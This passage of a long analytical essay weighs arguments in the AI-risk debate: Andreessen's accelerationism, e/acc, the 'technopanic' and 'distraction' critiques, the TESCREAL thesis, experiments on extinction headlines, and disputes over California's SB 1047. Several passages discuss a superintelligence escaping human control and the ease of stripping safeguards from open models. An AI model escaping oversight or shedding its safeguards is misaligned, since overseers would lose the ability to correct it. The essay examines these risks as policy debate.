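Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, and wants to counter them with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate the technology. He argues that stopping AI everywhere would take a world government that monitored every computer, so the West should race to win. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to an enforced international agreement, which is what Yudkowsky wanted. Racing also doesn't help if nobody can control a superintelligence, since the winner would lose control too. His goal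 of Western dominance also conflicts with his opposition to any restrictions on open-source AI, which Chinese developers can download like anyone else.

### The argument that delay costs lives

In the manifesto Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The full argument needs three premises:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, for example from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war.
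2. Slowing AI would postpone these benefits, so some people would die who could have lived.
3. Slowing AI would not save as many lives as it cost.

It follows that slowing AI would cost lives overall. Andreessen states the first two premises, but the manifesto contains no argument for the third.

The argument works well for some technologies. City Journal, which is published by a free-market think tank, cites research on Waymo's driverless taxis in *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026). It reports that they are up to 96% less likely than similar human-driven cars to be in crashes that injure someone. If that figure is roughly right, a state that bans them is accepting injuries it could prevent. The third premise is easy to defend here because nobody thinks a driverless taxi could end humanity.

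For superintelligence, the argument depends on the third premise. If, for illustration, advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in 10 million more deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the threshold would rise to 0.75 percentage points.

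Someone who thinks a year of safety research would reduce the risk by a percentage point should therefore support the delay. Andreessen, who thinks the risk is imaginary, should oppose the delay, and so should someone who fears extinction but expects a delay to give the lead to less careful developers. The calculation can't settle the dispute because it requires an estimate of how much risk speed adds, which is what the two sides disagree about.

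People who warn about AI risk reason the same way when they argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies large sacrifices. Both sides multiply an uncertain probability by an enormous number of lives, and each can make the other's policy look monstrous by treating its own estimate as settled. Andreessen complains that his opponents demand sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe they can't prove is coming, but the number of lives future AI would save is also unproven.

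The word "murder" also implies intent, although people who want to slow AI believe they are saving lives. *The Enemies of Progress*, published by From the New World, goes further, blaming opponents of nuclear power and cautious drug regulators for hundreds of thousands of American deaths. It argues that if progress is a moral good, some people must be "a fundamental moral evil". That doesn't follow, because people can obstruct something good by mistake. If causing deaths through a mistaken policy were murder, accelerationists who turned out to be wrong about extinction would be guilty of it too.

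### Baptists, bootleggers and cults

Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an alliance between sincere reformers and people who profit from reform. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers made fortunes because the ban closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is an existential risk, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who want rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a law to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks grew larger.

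This is a useful warning about regulatory capture, and a reason to check how a proposed law would affect small companies even if its supporters are sincere. But Andreessen extends the term "bootlegger" to anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic". A university researcher doesn't sell AI and gains no protection from competitors when governments license AI companies, so the comparison shows only that researchers have an interest in keeping their jobs.

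Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence that people are "paid to attack AI" and reached a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits as well as some dangers. He called Andreessen's description "a plain old lie", and added that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he will get richer if AI succeeds. *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"* (Leonhard, 2023) also called the essay "self-serving". Andreessen is open about his interest and ends by promising his firm's support to AI engineers, but he treats only his opponents' interests as a reason for suspicion.

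Andreessen acknowledges that questioning his opponents' motives is not enough and promises to consider their arguments on their merits. Partway through his discussion of extinction he returns to their motives, which he says he would "normally not do" but considers justified because their position is so extreme. He suggests that developers who warn about AI are boasting about its power, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk has become a cult.

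In the text on the a16z website, Andreessen introduces the cult charge with a list that includes the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. As evidence, he quotes an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming event will transform society, and adds his own words in brackets. One addition is "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had denied proposing such strikes. Much of the definition also fits Andreessen, who expects AI to transform society, announces "the good news" in both texts, and ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints". The resemblance doesn't show that either side's prediction is wrong.

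### The manifesto's enemies

Most paragraphs of the manifesto begin "We believe". Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* objected to an "absolutist framing" that discourages disagreement and fact-checking. The form does make the text easier to agree with than to check, and Andreessen offers the works of people he lists as patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

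In a section called "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people". He describes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as names for one campaign of demoralization that has lasted six decades. Grouping them lets him avoid answering any of them separately, though someone who moderates a social network has little in common with someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He soon returns to attacking people, saying that his opponents suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of bitterness and rage. He also says deceleration expresses a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death, although the people who signed the open letters of 2023 said they wanted to prevent deaths.

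Andreessen denies that the manifesto is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the text supports him, since Andreessen names socialism and "statism" as enemies and imagines 50 billion people spreading to other planets. Andreessen also praises free discourse, but he blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

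### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen's list of patron saints opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The founders base it on thermodynamics. Entropy, roughly the degree to which energy has spread out and become unusable, tends to increase in the universe as a whole. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that life arose because living matter is good at spreading energy out. The founders infer that a growing civilization continues this process and that people should help it along. They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, and they expect AI with general human-level ability to speed up that progress.

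Even if England is right about the origin of life, a physical tendency doesn't create a duty. Forest fires also spread energy out, and that is no reason to start one. The doctrine also gives humans no special value, because a machine civilization could rank higher on the scale than a human one. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News called some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling", including the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. Andreessen also wants vastly more energy, but he insists that the machines "work for us". Accelerationists who agree on speed can therefore differ on whether human extinction would be a catastrophe.

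The movement's supporters also have an argument that doesn't depend on physics. They usually consider the risk of extinction negligible, and add that many competing AI systems would contain any danger better than a government regulator could. This assumes that the competing systems would protect people and not only themselves. LeCun makes a similar argument about defensive AI assistants.

Much of e/acc's appeal comes from jokes and memes, such as the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", which swaps the initials of Amazon's founder. Investors such as Andreessen and Garry Tan could add "e/acc" to their profiles without committing to a theory of entropy. Irony also makes the movement hard to criticize, because a supporter can defend a claim about the "will of the universe" to one reader and call it a joke to another. Yudkowsky's April Fools' post about "death with dignity" caused similar confusion about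 how literally to take him.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification with a voice analysis. Verdon's supporters accused Forbes of doxxing him, while Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest.

Both positions have some merit. A pseudonym can protect a writer from harassment, and readers don't need a name to judge an argument about entropy. But Verdon led a movement that had wealthy backers and wanted to influence how governments treated a powerful industry, so the public had a legitimate interest in who he was and what he stood to gain. Forbes could hardly report his career and business interests without making him identifiable. Later that month he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast under his own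 name.

### The "technopanic" argument

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) makes the strongest sober version of the accelerationist case, without relying on cosmic purposes or accusations of murder. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley wrote it for the Abundance Institute, a Utah organisation that favours "innovation-friendly policy". They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real dangers and that many of AI's critics are level-headed. But they argue that AI companies and safety groups gain publicity or funding from frightening claims, news outlets repeat the claims because fear attracts readers, and worried voters then push politicians to pass laws that block useful inventions.

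Weiss-Blatt and colleagues have good evidence that fear attracts attention. A Guardian editor reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse. One of them, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many experts feared extinction.

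The evidence that the warnings changed public opinion is weaker. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll on 15 February 2023, a day before the New York Times article that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call the turning point in coverage, and five weeks before the date they give for the pause letter. Neither the article nor the letter can have caused the increase. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That timing fits better, but people may have been worried about jobs or privacy. The claim about laws has the same problem. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count nearly 600 state bills by April 2024, but they concede that most governments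 had not acted on the more drastic proposals, and their example of a ban, Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT, concerned privacy.

They also list signs of panic in writing, including religious language, references to films, demands for sweeping controls and silence about trade-offs. Silence about trade-offs is a reasonable test, though Yudkowsky, their first example of extreme rhetoric, said openly that his plan risked nuclear war. Demands for sweeping controls are a poor test, because whether controls are excessive depends on how large the danger is. The authors use alarming comparisons themselves when they cite the wartime internment of Japanese people in the United States as an example of what fear can do.

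A risk advocate can also question the main historical example used by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would probably end within the century unless a single world government controlled all major weapons. No such government emerged and humanity has survived so far, which they credit to largely voluntary management of nuclear weapons. But governments also relied on binding treaties, inspections and export controls, so the example supports strict rules short of a world government at least as well as it supports light regulation.

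The paper advises policymakers to respond to actual harms instead of hypothetical ones. Basharzad, a free-market researcher, applies the same principle to jobs and wants governments to do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Governments could not reverse human extinction, so the advice is sound for that risk only if extinction is very unlikely or precautions would have very large downsides.

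Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected the panic to fade as people became familiar with AI, but did not say when. In February 2026 City Journal still complained that predictions of disaster made it hard to introduce new technology. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to newsletter readers, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI.

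Andreessen's firm has continued to promote both of his texts. In January 2026 it reissued two podcast episodes from 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* and *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. The summary of the second still calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". By then Andreessen was also helping to fund campaigns for the 2026 elections.

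## The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Accelerationists object to extinction warnings because the warnings might slow AI down. Critics focused on present harms want governments to restrain AI companies, and they object because they think the warnings help those companies. They argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Some add that the fear of extinction grew out of a disreputable tradition, but whether extinction talk distracts from present harms doesn't depend on where the fear came from.

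### The claim about attention

In June 2023, the month of Andreessen's first essay, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the reasoning: the idea of an all-powerful AI drives countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them, and it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules. Andreessen feared instead that such talk would lead to too much regulation. Both predictions could come true if the warnings produced strict rules for giant models and none for biased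 hiring software.

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of Gebru's research institute and the linguist Emily Bender, lists harms that these critics want people to notice, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through software that manages workers, and the often traumatic job of labelling data for chatbots' safety filters. Hanna and Bender, who were judging the chatbots of 2023, consider extinction a fantasy because, in their view, language models match patterns without understanding or reasoning. They write that "AI doomers" rely on "junk science", such as a Microsoft paper that claimed to find sparks of general intelligence in GPT-4, and reports from OpenAI that outsiders cannot check because the company keeps its training data secret.

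The complaint about secrecy is sound, but the extinction argument is about systems that companies plan to build, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4 having any intelligence. The evidence of distraction is also thin. Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless and more concerned with apocalyptic threats than real ones. But weak commitments on apocalyptic threats don't show that the government would otherwise have demanded strong ones on present harms.

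A more moderate essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), makes a case that doesn't depend on extinction being impossible. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and probably climate change were already under way. It also argues that if the people who signed the Statement on AI Risk believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. That is a fair point against anyone who claims the danger is immediate, but a danger twenty years away might still need work now.

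Bender was still making the charge in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

People who call extinction talk a distraction are claiming that it draws attention away from present harms, and judging that those harms deserve the attention more. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% could agree with the first point and welcome the shift in attention.

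### The claim about ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the second charge in an April 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings with technology, and Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variants whose followers look forward to immortality, self-improving AI and the settlement of space. Rationalism is the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the people who might live in the far future.

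*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarizes the thesis that the wish to build AI with general human-level ability has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this view, racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Torres, a former longtermist, had set out much of the evidence in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in June 2023. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* shaped the extinction argument, once sent a racist email to an Extropian mailing list. He also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than clever ones. These facts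 are damaging to Bostrom, but they are weak evidence of what attitudes are "widespread" among thousands of engineers. Establishing that would take a survey or a study of how AI companies treat people.

Torres groups risk advocates and accelerationists together under the label "TESCREAL". Both expect superintelligence to transform everything, but they disagree about whether people will be able to control it. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes two versions of this belief, one in which superintelligence makes people immortal and one in which it escapes control and may destroy them. Andreessen seemed to enjoy the label and for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

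In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, for example that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But not everyone in the debate shares these assumptions. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who believes one item on the TESCREAL list as believing them all. Torres's definition encourages this, because it includes anyone "linked to" more than one of the movements.

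### When ancestry is evidence

The origin of an idea doesn't make it false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and researchers now use their methods to measure racial bias in software. If, as Torres argues, the same tradition produced both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, their shared origin can't be used to determine which of them is right about extinction.

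Where a belief came from does matter when people accept it on the believers' authority. If hundreds of experts had all absorbed the fear of extinction from one internet forum, their agreement would count for little more than a single opinion. This is relevant to the Statement on AI Risk, which offered its signatories' names and no argument. A critic who used this point against the Statement would have to show that most signatories got their views that way. Torres's examples of TESCREALists include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman, but not Hinton or Bengio.

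Ancestry also matters when an argument relies on an inherited premise. Bostrom has written that the future could contain 10^58 simulated people. If each of them counts as much as a living person, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^50 is worth 100 million lives. Anyone who rejects longtermism can reject that calculation. But someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive, and thinks a precaution would reduce the risk by one percentage point, still expects it to save 80 million of them. Brennan argues that Torres and longtermists really disagree about the facts, since anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it.

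Brennan's argument works for whether to worry about extinction, but less well for what people may do to prevent it. Torres reports that when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent superintelligence, he answered that enough people should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who counts only the living would consider a war with so few survivors nearly as bad as extinction, while someone who counts trillions of future people would consider it far better. Torres has identified a difference in values that voters should know about before they accept a policy that risks nuclear war.

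### Price's answer to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the editorial within weeks. *Nature and the machines*, an early version of the reply written with Matthew Connelly, called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) develops the argument from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

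Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather would damage the rubber seals on its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For a technology that might kill 8 billion people, Price proposes a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which he estimates has one serious accident in 10 million flights. He concludes that people who dismiss the danger carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, just as a criminal court demands more of the prosecution than of the defence.

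An obvious objection is that the rule would forbid almost everything, because anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Those probabilities are enough to justify investigating the risk, and to criticize *Nature*'s editors for dismissing it without, in his view, considering the consequences of being wrong. They don't establish how much money or attention the work should get, which also depends on whether it would make anyone safer. Nobody can estimate the danger of an uninvented technology to within 1 in 10 million, so no sceptic could meet that standard, however good their reasons.

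Price also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk, since any sensible system of regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students who work on AI safety, argued in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction threats. But Price concedes that time and money are limited, so his reply doesn't settle whether one concern is displacing the other.

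### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues address that question. They are mostly academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so one of them has a stake in the answer. They noticed that critics made the distraction argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and rebuilt it from those sources. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

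1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The conclusion of the argument is that extinction talk, if it has these effects, distracts from harm that AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would distract from that harm.

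Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that executives are prominent in most industries and usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did. They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and note that Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024. They answer the claim about politicians by citing laws and orders that address present harms. They also reject the argument's last step, because attention to one risk from AI can increase attention to others.

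These examples refute the claim that talk of extinction has driven present harms off the agenda. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, because nobody can observe what Google or a legislature would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which a developer worried about extinction might think useless.

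They also examine the view that governments can prevent an AI catastrophe just by tackling ordinary human failings such as carelessness and malice. They reply that finding out which failings matter may require studying the extreme scenarios. If every mistake counts as a human failing, the advice is true but too broad to act on.

Another popular argument is that people will have many chances to stop a superintelligence, by refusing to build it, withholding electricity or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these chances would help much once it existed, because by definition it would plan and persuade far better than people. They note that the pause letter was an attempt to use an early chance. The argument therefore supports a pause at least as well as it supports ignoring the danger.

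### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024: in February with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

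Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated "capability" (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), "likelihood" (the chance that the problem would occur within ten years) and "impact" (how significant it would be if it did).

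The table gives the changes among people who read extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
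|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
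| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scales. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings in the table rose and one fell, and the clearest change, in Study 1, was a rise. Reading about extinction may make people warier of AI in general.

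The one rating that fell was impact in Study 2, which dropped by 0.42 points. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is hardly different from 0.049, which would have met the conventional threshold. A better reason to doubt the drop is that it didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The p-values there imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely, but a very small one remains possible. Study 3 also included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. Either change, or chance, could have contributed to the difference in results.

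In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They scored the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps both scores were near the top of the scale, or perhaps people found it hard to take a survey question about extinction seriously.

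Rating scales are also a limited test of distraction, because a person can rate two problems 9 out of 10 but can't spend the same hour on both. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures, which come closer to forcing a choice, but the article's main results are about the ratings.

### Repeated exposure, editors, funders and legislators

Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for following months of news. The control group had also lived through the extinction coverage of 2023 before the first experiment began. If that coverage had already changed what people worried about, it would have changed the control group too, and comparing the groups would not show that effect.

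No independent replication of the experiments seems to have appeared. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still calls the question contested. It takes the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction talk simply distracts individuals, but leaves open its effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

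The evidence about editors mostly goes against the critics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk was a small part of news coverage in 27 countries. Societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal, cognitive and content-safety risks, with existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. Bender is right that environmental damage gets little notice, but extinction stories are too rare to be an obvious cause. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists stress tangible harms, such as misinformation, more than academic papers on AI risk do. Neither analysis can show what editors would have published if nobody had warned of extinction.

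Present-harms critics compete for grants, so they have a stake in the claim that extinction talk draws funders away. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the open letters, it gave the institute another $1.1 million over two years. One funder's decisions can't rule out losses elsewhere, but these grants don't fit a sudden collapse in support.

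Both sides can cite government actions. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasized existential risk, a focus that Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. His choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction talk had dominated lawmakers' attention, though they don't show what else the legislature might have done in the months it spent on the bill he vetoed.

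## California's SB 1047: claims, counterclaims and polls in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in February 2024. According to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it in September. Its sponsors were the youth organisation Encode Justice, the campaign group Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the Statement on AI Risk. Wiener rewrote the bill several times in response to critics, so whether a claim about it was true often depends on when someone made it.

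### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

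Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, have a way to shut it down, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy of the plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was "unreasonable", the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and they could not punish whistleblowers.

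The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. The largest fines applied only if the violation caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The final bill contained no prison sentences.

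### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, wrote a letter opposing the bill that roughly 140 AI start-ups also signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. In it, Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did contain a criminal penalty at the time, because companies had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but in California people commit perjury only if they state something they know is false. Wiener (2024) made this point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, writing that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury".

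Andreessen's firm made a narrower claim. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to a new state agency could land a developer in jail. That was true of deliberate lies, but a worried founder could easily think it covered honest mistakes. When Wiener objected, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that his account of perjury was "generally correct" and made a better argument. Company officers would have to swear to the size of harms that hadn't happened and the chance that their own precautions would fail. Their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the lists useless, and large companies could afford the lawyers more easily than small ones. The firm also claimed that officers might be prosecuted for leaving out a very unlikely danger, but an officer who honestly considers a danger too remote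 to list isn't lying.

The threat of jail sounded more plausible because other opponents claimed that the bill demanded certainty. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that, to qualify for an exemption, developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The version before the California Legislature in April let developers claim this exemption if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is a high standard but not a guarantee. They could also follow the safety rules without claiming the exemption. If they claimed it wrongly but in good faith, they could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until they met the other rules.

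In August the legislature replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that this probably changed little, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury. But after the amendment, every version of the jail claim was false.

### Start-ups and open models

Critics who said the bill would burden start-ups had a good case in April. The bill then set no minimum training cost, and it applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training keeps getting cheaper, a small company might have built such a model within a few years. From the New World objected that the bill didn't specify the benchmarks for this comparison. By July Wiener had added the $100 million minimum, and he told the two investment firms that the bill covered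 "only large labs, not startups".

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's $100 million minimum "largely meaningless" because many start-ups had raised more than that to train their models. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model. The American Prospect reported in late August that $100 million was more than the estimated cost of any known model.

The firm's second objection was stronger. The July version set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, so Wiener was wrong to write that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. The legislature later added the $10 million minimum. Brookings lists this objection among the misrepresentations, although it accurately described the text Andreessen Horowitz was quoting. The firm did overstate the bill's reach when it added that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under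 the final text, a company that modified someone else's model became a "developer" only if its fine-tuning exceeded the thresholds.

Anyone may download and modify an open model, and its developer can't switch off the downloaded copies. Y Combinator argued that requiring a shutdown mechanism and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban" on developing open models, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, made a similar argument. The bill's April text gave this fear some support because it defined a shutdown as stopping all copies on computers under the control "of a person", without specifying that this person was the developer. In June the legislature limited the requirement to modified and unmodified copies that the developer controlled, but left the words "a covered model" elsewhere in the definition without that limit. Brookings therefore considers it unclear whether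 Li, who spoke out after June, misrepresented the bill. The August amendments removed the ambiguity, and the final bill's shutdown requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's control.

Li also said that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models. That was wrong, because by then the bill covered only very expensive models.

The amendments resolved only part of the worry about open models. Developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm. According to Brookings, determined people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have been unable to release it openly. That would have restricted the most dangerous open models without banning open models in general,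 but Wiener still exaggerated when he wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle" their development.

### The charge of a doomsday lobby

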